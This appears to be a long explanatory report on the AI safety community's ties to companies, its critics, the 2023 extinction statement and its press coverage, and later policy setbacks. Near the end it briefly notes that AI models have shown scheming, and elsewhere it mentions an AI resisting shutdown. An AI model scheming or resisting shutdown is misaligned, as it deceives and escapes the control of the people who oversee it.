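### Ties to AI companies

The people who study AI companies' products are often former colleagues, friends or relatives of the people who work at those companies. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google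 DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

Some critics conclude that the community exaggerates the danger to help the companies market their products. But the community's ties to these companies could also make researchers play the danger down. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything that might look bad. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. If these accounts are typical, research that companies publish about their own models probably understates the problems.

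Transformer's sources mostly say that people handle these conflicts in good faith. Some donors have taken steps to reduce the conflicts. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle so that they wouldn't profit personally. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports that Coefficient is arranging for equity from some investments to go to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies those policies would affect.

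Moskovitz and Tuna's arrangement prevents personal gain, but their giving will still grow if Anthropic does well. A successful campaign to stop companies from training larger models would shrink the fortunes that pay for much of AI safety. This financial interest is a good reason to look for evaluators with other sources of money. But it isn't evidence about whether the models are dangerous, and because it could make the warnings either too weak or too strong, it doesn't justify assuming that they are too strong.

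### The charge of eugenic roots

In a 2024 paper, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarises the argument. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope technology will radically transform human life.

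According to Gebru and Torres, these movements inherited the idea of perfecting humanity and now hope to reach utopia through AGI. This would help explain why people who warn about AGI are often close to the people who build it. Some of OpenAI's early donors, for example, were afraid of the technology it was developing.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes TESCREAL as a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets, for example, may have no interest in living forever or uploading her mind. Gebru and Torres's argument allows for some of this variation. According to a summary of their paper by the educational organisation Globaia, not everyone associated with the TESCREAL ideologies holds all the views in the group, and many people working on AI don't know they are close to these ideologies.

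An idea's history doesn't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is valid regardless of his politics. Wiener's warning came decades before effective altruism or the rationalist forums, so people can arrive at the worry without those movements.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the community's values. People who disagree about what humanity should become will also disagree about which futures count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects longtermism might also give less priority to preventing extinction, although the death of everyone now alive would be terrible on almost any moral view. The association could also damage trust today, because LessWrong still hosts posts on "techno-eugenics", according to Transformer. Readers who find those posts repellent may not read the ones on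 alignment.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums to effective altruist causes through the Future Fund, a grantmaker linked to his exchange, FTX. Ahmed and colleagues describe how many of its grants helped spread the community's ideas about AI. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund dissolved, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

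Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, so FTX's collapse is a rough test of how much a donor's disgrace hurts the people he supported. The community kept growing, and its number of full-time workers almost tripled between 2022 and 2025. Ahmed and colleagues described it in 2024 as still strong. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and the surge of interest in AI could have hidden considerable damage.

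Effective altruism may have suffered more than AI safety. Forbes India says that the movement got a lot of unwanted attention because of Bankman-Fried, and that Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei have also distanced themselves from it, though they could have other reasons, such as not wanting customers to associate their company with any movement.

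Growth in staff and budgets is evidence of influence, but measuring the damage to trust would require surveys that used the same questions about effective altruism before and after November 2022. Pollsters would also need to ask whether respondents had heard of the movement, because a scandal can't lower the opinion of those who haven't.

A critic could fairly say that a community devoted to foreseeing disasters failed to foresee the fraud at FTX, which was a disaster for the community itself. FTX's professional investors missed the fraud too, but they hadn't asked the world to trust their judgement about catastrophes. This failure is a reason to doubt the community's judgement of people, but only a weak reason to doubt its arguments about AI.

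### Publication and peer review

Krueger says that until recently most academics considered the community "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. She says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

Publication counts also point to growing acceptance. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keyword lists and then a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 total of 1,275 leaves out two of the largest conferences. AI conferences grew over the same period, so safety and ethics may have increased much less as a share of all AI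 research.

About 45% of the 6,442 papers matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both. But "safety" in such counts includes plenty of ordinary engineering. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that the safety papers most often dealt with problems such as poor modelling choices, unreliable benchmarks, and systems that fit their training data too closely. Accepting a paper on these problems does not mean that a conference endorses the argument that AI could kill everyone.

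How many papers count as safety research also depends on the definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That would include work on racial bias in hiring software. They argue that this definition doesn't match how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

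Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. They could take ethics papers from the proceedings of two established conferences, but they had to collect most of the safety papers from the websites of organisations and individual researchers. So although reviewers at general AI conferences accept safety papers, much of the field's work appears without any review.

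A conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now publishes papers from both fields. Its 2026 proceedings include a proposal for an international halt by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which shows that the founding organisation's work now reaches beyond online forums. They say they won't fully defend their claim that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. The paper is mainly about what governments should do if they accept that the danger is serious.

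### Safety and ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair automated decisions. Some say talk of extinction distracts from these harms. Some safety researchers find the ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system.

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship of papers to measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Of the collaborations they classified as within or between the groups, 83% were within one group. They also counted the steps between safety and ethics researchers through chains of co-authors. Only 16.9% of these pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

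The groups do seem to keep apart, but two of the paper's own figures make the split look less dramatic. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they take as a sign that the links are fragile. But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of that concentration arises because a few people in AI research co-author papers with many others.

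Co-authorship data also can't show whether the two groups read and cite each other. Roytburg and Miller did not use citations, which they consider a noisier measure, but they acknowledge that ideas may spread between people who never work together. An ethics researcher who cites ten safety papers but has never written with any of the people who wrote them would look isolated from safety researchers in their data.

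The two literatures do overlap in subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields study how to explain AI decisions, whether benchmarks can be trusted, and how to govern AI. They also found that the wording of titles and abstracts has grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that part of the recent change may come from researchers in both fields using AI tools that make everyone's writing sound the same.

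## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and its press coverage

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed. It calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The statement made it harder to dismiss extinction from AI as a fringe worry.

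Krueger, the Montreal professor who asked safety researchers why they avoid peer review, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers.

### From the pause letter to the statement

Two months earlier, another non-profit had published a much longer appeal. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they wouldn't. The letter also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on AI-generated content and public money for safety research. It warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control,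 and didn't use the word "extinction".

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks. Few of the signatories came from the leading AI companies.

Because the letter was detailed, readers found much to object to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Yudkowsky called it a step in the right direction but wouldn't sign it, according to *On the FLI open letter*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four experts said they were concerned that the letter had cited their work.

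Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the May 2023 statement to 22 words. He told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text. He told the New York Times that he didn't want a menu of 30 possible interventions, because that would dilute the message.

According to the Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI. It then reached the leading companies, where some employees signed it. By publication day it had more than 350 signatures, which the organisers had checked by email or personal contact.

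Altman signed this time, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. It also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories.

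*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune, gives a less flattering explanation for the company signatures. Meyer thinks the lack of detail attracted executives because the statement makes their technology sound powerful without limiting what they can do. That is plausible, and signing committed them to nothing. But Altman had already told the US Senate that he wanted regulation, and the theory doesn't explain why professors with no AI company to promote also signed.

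### What a signature commits the signer to

The statement gives no probability, date, cause or policy. Signing it commits a person only to the view that extinction from AI deserves the kind of priority the world gives to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely can sign it, and so can Yudkowsky, who thinks it nearly certain. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he called the statement "a tent large enough to include me" and said it sounds true on either view.

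The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. When he signed, he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, not on the word "extinction". He thought the world could surely put as much effort into AI risk as into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He was surprised when newspapers reported that experts were warning of extinction, and he concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

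Schneier's mistake is probably unusual, since "extinction" comes early in a very short sentence. But he is right about the level of priority the statement sets. If governments neglect preparation for pandemics, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, giving AI the same priority might not mean doing much.

Narayanan and two other critics argued that most signers probably think runaway AI is some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. Schneier agreed. The organisers didn't ask signers when they expected runaway AI, so the signatures don't show whether most signers held this view.

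We can't tell from 350 signatures what share of AI researchers agree with the statement, because we don't know how many people saw it and declined to sign. AI Impacts' surveys are much better evidence about that. Concern didn't rise overall between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that the statement changed few researchers' estimates of the risk.

Hendrycks had a different aim. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for people who had expressed their fears only in private, and its preamble refers to creating "common knowledge" that many experts take the danger seriously. Suppose ten researchers all worry about extinction, but each thinks the others would laugh at her. If they see one another's names on a public list, they can discuss the risk openly without any of them having changed her mind about AI. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed this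 hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable.

The statement therefore did more for scientific acceptance than for belief. It also gave journalists a list of eminent people to quote.

### Whether the public agreed

On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to American adults and asked whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it. It recruited 2,503 people from Prolific, an online panel, and analysed the answers of the 2,407 who passed its attention checks. It estimated how opinion varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the make-up of the US population to calculate a national figure.

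| Response to the statement | Agreement question | Support question |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 59% | 58% |
| Neutral | 12% | 18% |
| Against | 26% | 22% |

Every age group had a majority in favour, although people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. Elsey and Moss, who wrote the report, warn that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to carry it out. Someone may like the idea of a global priority but oppose a pause that would delay new medicines. They add that a person may also want strict rules for AI without thinking it as dangerous as nuclear war.

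The same poll asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. In April, Rethink Priorities had offered a scale of words instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". Public opinion can't have changed that much in two months, so many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" will evidently still write down 5 or 10% when asked for a number. Neither result reliably measures how many Americans expect extinction.

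In June, most people (68%) also worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's effects on their daily lives. The share who didn't worry at all had fallen from 27% in April to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random person from June would have been more worried than a random person from April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The signing of the statement and the first days of coverage fell between the two polls, and any effect they had on public worry was small.

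### Four ways of telling the story

The most common headlines treated the statement as a warning from people in a position to know. The New York Times wrote that industry leaders were warning of a "risk of extinction", and the BBC's headline was similar. Such headlines lend the signers' authority to the claim and can also exaggerate what they said, as Schneier found.

Other stories were about disagreement among experts. Reuters had focused its coverage of the pause letter on researchers who objected to it, and Meyer quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the harms that companies cause in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Readers of a story with one expert on each side learn that the question is open, which it is, but not whether the experts divide 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

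Some journalists focused more on the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Roose remarked on how strange it was for executives to race to build something they called a grave risk. Reporters also noted who had not signed. These are fair questions about trust, but such stories can tell readers a good deal about Altman's motives without explaining why an AI might resist shutdown.

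Science fiction supplied a fourth framing. Horvathova's thesis at the London School of Economics examined how British news stories about AI as an existential risk draw on science fiction. Films give readers a quick but usually wrong picture of the danger, in which a machine hates people. They also make the danger easy to laugh off. Because Horvathova closely analysed a selection of articles, the thesis can show how the framing works but not how common it is.

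### How much coverage extinction gets

The largest of the content analyses suggests that extinction takes up a small part of AI news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles that 168 news outlets in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that mention effects of AI and to summarise the harmful ones. It produced 47,731 summaries of harms from 16,312 articles. The team then sorted the harms into six categories, listed here from most to least common:

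1. Societal risks
2. Legal and rights-related risks
3. Content safety risks
4. Cognitive risks
5. Existential risks
6. Environmental risks

If each harm belongs to one category, the fifth most common category can't make up more than 20% of the harms, since four others are at least as large. Its share is probably well below that, because the team describes the distribution as skewed towards societal risks. The share is of harms rather than articles, so an article that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph may add as much to the count as one entirely about it.

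The ranking may also be skewed, because the team could retrieve only about 26% of the articles it had identified. Most of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented. And because the ranking covers 34 months, extinction could have dominated AI coverage in the week of 30 May 2023 and still have come fifth overall.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, covers 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period, but uses a classification from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common type overall and in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. Both studies drew on the same news database, so the result isn't independent confirmation. It does show how much a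 ranking depends on the categories, since environmental harm came last as its own category but was part of the most common one when the researchers grouped it with jobs and inequality.

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found that their AI coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. Another study covered The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the statement's release. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers' AI coverage was more critical and nuanced than people had assumed.

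AI news became more alarming after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) searched articles for "frames", the standard situations that particular words call to mind. The verb "warn", for example, implies someone who warns, someone who listens and a danger. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it, and the share of the warning frame rose up to threefold.

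However, a teacher's warning that pupils will cheat with ChatGPT falls under the same frame as Hinton's warning of extinction. The study shows that the press wrote more about danger in general, so extinction may have remained a minor theme.

### The distraction objection

Many critics of the statement objected less to its claim about extinction than to the attention that claim received. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and a similarly dismissive Washington Post article. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords took a milder position. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers,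 but it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into causal steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have effects such as more hype and investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives, and those effects supposedly draw attention away from present harms. Testing the objection requires checking whether each effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms.

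ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in AI investment. People saw an impressive product, put money into AI, and then some of them began to worry about where it was heading. The argument about executives is stronger. If they use their new prominence to argue that companies should regulate themselves, they could well draw attention away from harms their products already cause.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the distraction happens in readers' minds. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), they ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific:

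- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants were assigned to groups that read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

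Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. If extinction stories distract readers from present harms, the first group should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
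| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would pass by chance even if none were true.

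The headlines raised people's concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the increase was 0.31 points and the evidence for it was weak. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, perhaps because a frightening headline about AI makes other complaints about AI more believable.

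The exception is the Study 2 result for impact. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction objection predicts, and the adjusted p-value was just above the significance threshold. Study 3 didn't replicate the finding. Its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 points but consistent with a fall of 0.1. The unweighted average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

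Participants in Study 3 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also rated the two as roughly equal in impact, which is hard to take literally if an existential harm could kill everyone. Some may have given both a high score because the scale stops at 10, while others may never have pictured extinction in any detail.

These experiments are good evidence that readers who worry about extinction don't stop caring about biased software. But the participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, which isn't the same as reading such stories for years. They also didn't have to choose between risks, and could rate everything 9 out of 10. The critics' main concern is that attention is limited. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and uses four for loss of control, it has six left for everything else, even if its members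 care about discrimination as much as before.

Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' concerns, not the attention of legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. To test that argument, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and enforcement cases over several years and check whether those about present harms fell as talk of extinction grew. They would also need to allow for ChatGPT, which increased interest in every kind of AI risk and may have increased the total time committees spent on AI.

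### Too much alarm or too little

Some critics think the press has made people far too frightened. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the panic over AI has been much more extreme than the one over social media. Its writer, who had earlier published a book on the backlash against technology companies, asked AI journalists why. One answered that people intuitively understand how much more AI could do than Facebook. Meyer also thought the statement would feed a moral panic, and said that moral panics seldom produce good policy.

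Krueger has the opposite complaint. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), which he published the month before the statement, describes a White House press conference at which somebody asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill literally everyone, and the press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter. Krueger blames researchers more than reporters, and told the Canadian MPs that the taboo in his field had set back the public conversation by years. Before 2023, a journalist writing about extinction would have struggled to find many established scientists willing to be quoted.

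Older studies of AI news partly support him. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), one analysis found that most AI reporting between 1956 and 2018 was positive, and another found that AI coverage in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018 was mainly about business and technology. But a third, of 30 years of New York Times coverage, found growing concern about loss of control, so the press hadn't ignored the subject completely.

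The complaints of neglect and panic are mostly about different years, and both could be right. Coverage that was close to nothing for decades and then jumped in a few months would look like neglect to someone who had waited for it and like panic to everyone else. The share of coverage extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, which counting articles can't establish. Someone who accepts a 5% chance would consider fifth place among six kinds of harm far too low, while someone who thinks the idea is science fiction would consider it too high.

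More than three years after the statement, coverage of extinction risk had spread beyond the specialist press. In September 2026, Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that people outside the AI companies heard the warnings as a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But Axios noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

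## Standing with governments and the press, late 2023 to early 2026

By September 2026, extinction from AI had become a mainstream news topic. According to Insider.gr, the "doomers" (people who predict that AI will end in catastrophe) had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until shortly before then. AI models had shown some worrying tendencies, such as scheming, but most people focused on AI's potential economic benefits and dangers.

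Between late 2023 and early 2026, the AI safety community lost a lot of influence over governments and companies. A group can lose influence because people don't believe its warnings, or because they believe them but decide that something else matters more. Prominent people publicly dismissed the danger in only two of the seven setbacks below.

| Setback | Mainly affected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
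| OpenAI's board fails to remove Sam Altman, November 2023 | Influence, trust | Altman had not been candid with the board |
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Influence | The bill covered the wrong systems and could hold back innovation |
| Paris summit sidelines safety, February 2025 | Influence, perhaps belief | Economic opportunity; extinction is "science fiction" |
| Britain renames its safety institute, February 2025 | Very little | A clearer focus on security |
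| The United States renames its safety institute, June 2025 | Influence | Censorship, regulation and foreign competition |
| Reaction to GPT-5, August 2025 | Belief | No AI was racing ahead of the others |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Influence, trust | Competitors would not pause |

Politicians may not give their real reasons for a decision. One who gives in to lobbyists is unlikely to say so, and his later decisions may be better evidence of what he thinks.

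### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

The period began with a success when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 29 signatories to the summit's declaration. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary, the safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the Bletchley summit recognised risks ranging from AI-assisted bioweapons to the difficulty of controlling more autonomous systems. He thinks it was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that the leading companies would succeed in building AGI.

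The same month, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the world's first publicly backed one. The United States created its own within NIST, its national standards agency. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and CSIS reports that many did.

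These were gains in scientific acceptance and influence, because governments were now paying scientists to study dangers that most academics had recently considered fringe. But testing a model costs a company much less than delaying it, so the institutes were only modest evidence of influence over what companies build.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023, a charity's board had overall control of OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November, two weeks after Bletchley, the board dismissed Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced his departure and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*).

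Altman's removal lasted less than a week. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft hired Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* adds that Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Altman then returned with a new board.

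Many commentators treated this as a defeat for people who wanted AI to develop more slowly. *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, Portside's repost of a New York Times column, described the fight as at least partly between two visions of AI, and judged that one side had "clearly won out". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, said in Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" (EA is effective altruism).

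It is disputed whether the board removed Altman because of safety concerns. According to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and found that there had been a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that in May 2024 former board members claimed safety concerns had made the removal necessary, and that the new board cited the review in reply. Each side had a reason to prefer its own account, since a safety problem would look worse than a management problem for a company that sells AI, and directors whose decision failed would look better if they had been trying to protect humanity.

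Whatever the motive, the AI safety community lost influence because of the episode. A charity's board had the legal power to overrule the people who stood to profit from OpenAI, but that power was of little use when the staff could leave for Microsoft and take their knowledge with them. The community probably lost trust too, because the board never gave the public a convincing explanation and much of the press associated its decision with effective altruism.

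Nothing that happened in those few days was evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The board lost mainly because of commercial interest and the staff's loyalty to Altman. Investors were reportedly about to value OpenAI at $80 billion, and the board needed the employees' support to overrule them.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have been a much stronger safeguard than a company's own board. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It would also have required developers to be able to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

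The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Getting it through the legislature just over a year after the centre's statement on extinction was a sign of influence, even though Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
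- It ignored how people use a system. A large model doing something basic would have faced strict rules, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do and how that is changing.

He also worried about curtailing innovation, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. But he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that he disagreed with people who see no problem to solve.

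The first objection works only if a partial law would make people careless. Otherwise, if small models can be dangerous too, the legislature could extend the law to them, and leaving the large ones uncovered as well makes nobody safer. The second objection makes sense for harms such as a biased hiring tool, where the danger depends on the use, but less sense for loss of control, where the danger depends mostly on what the model can do.

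The third objection is the most troublesome for people worried about extinction. Newsom praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and said he had recently signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance, so a governor who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe can still reject almost any law meant to prevent extinction.

The bill's supporters blamed the industry for the veto. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the veto hurt anyone who wants "oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm called the veto a dangerous gamble but said the bill had "inspired a national movement".

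Commercial interest very likely mattered, since Silicon Valley opposed the bill and Newsom wrote about the industry's importance to the state. However, in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This suggests that he was not simply hiding disbelief. The veto delayed and weakened regulation, but the AI safety community got part of what it wanted a year later.

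### The International AI Safety Report and the Paris summit

At Bletchley, governments had also agreed to support a scientific review of the risks. Yoshua Bengio led it, and an interim version appeared at the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out about a week before the third summit, which was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than a hundred people took part in the report, according to CSIS.

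The report helped loss of control gain scientific acceptance, because an international group of experts now reviews the subject alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, although they disagree about how likely it is. The report also gave ministers a respectable source to cite. According to RUSI, however, discussion of the report in Paris took place in a back room.

The French government had changed the event's name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and wanted to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in investment. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the AI safety community had been wrong to expect governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley.

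At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already on top (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

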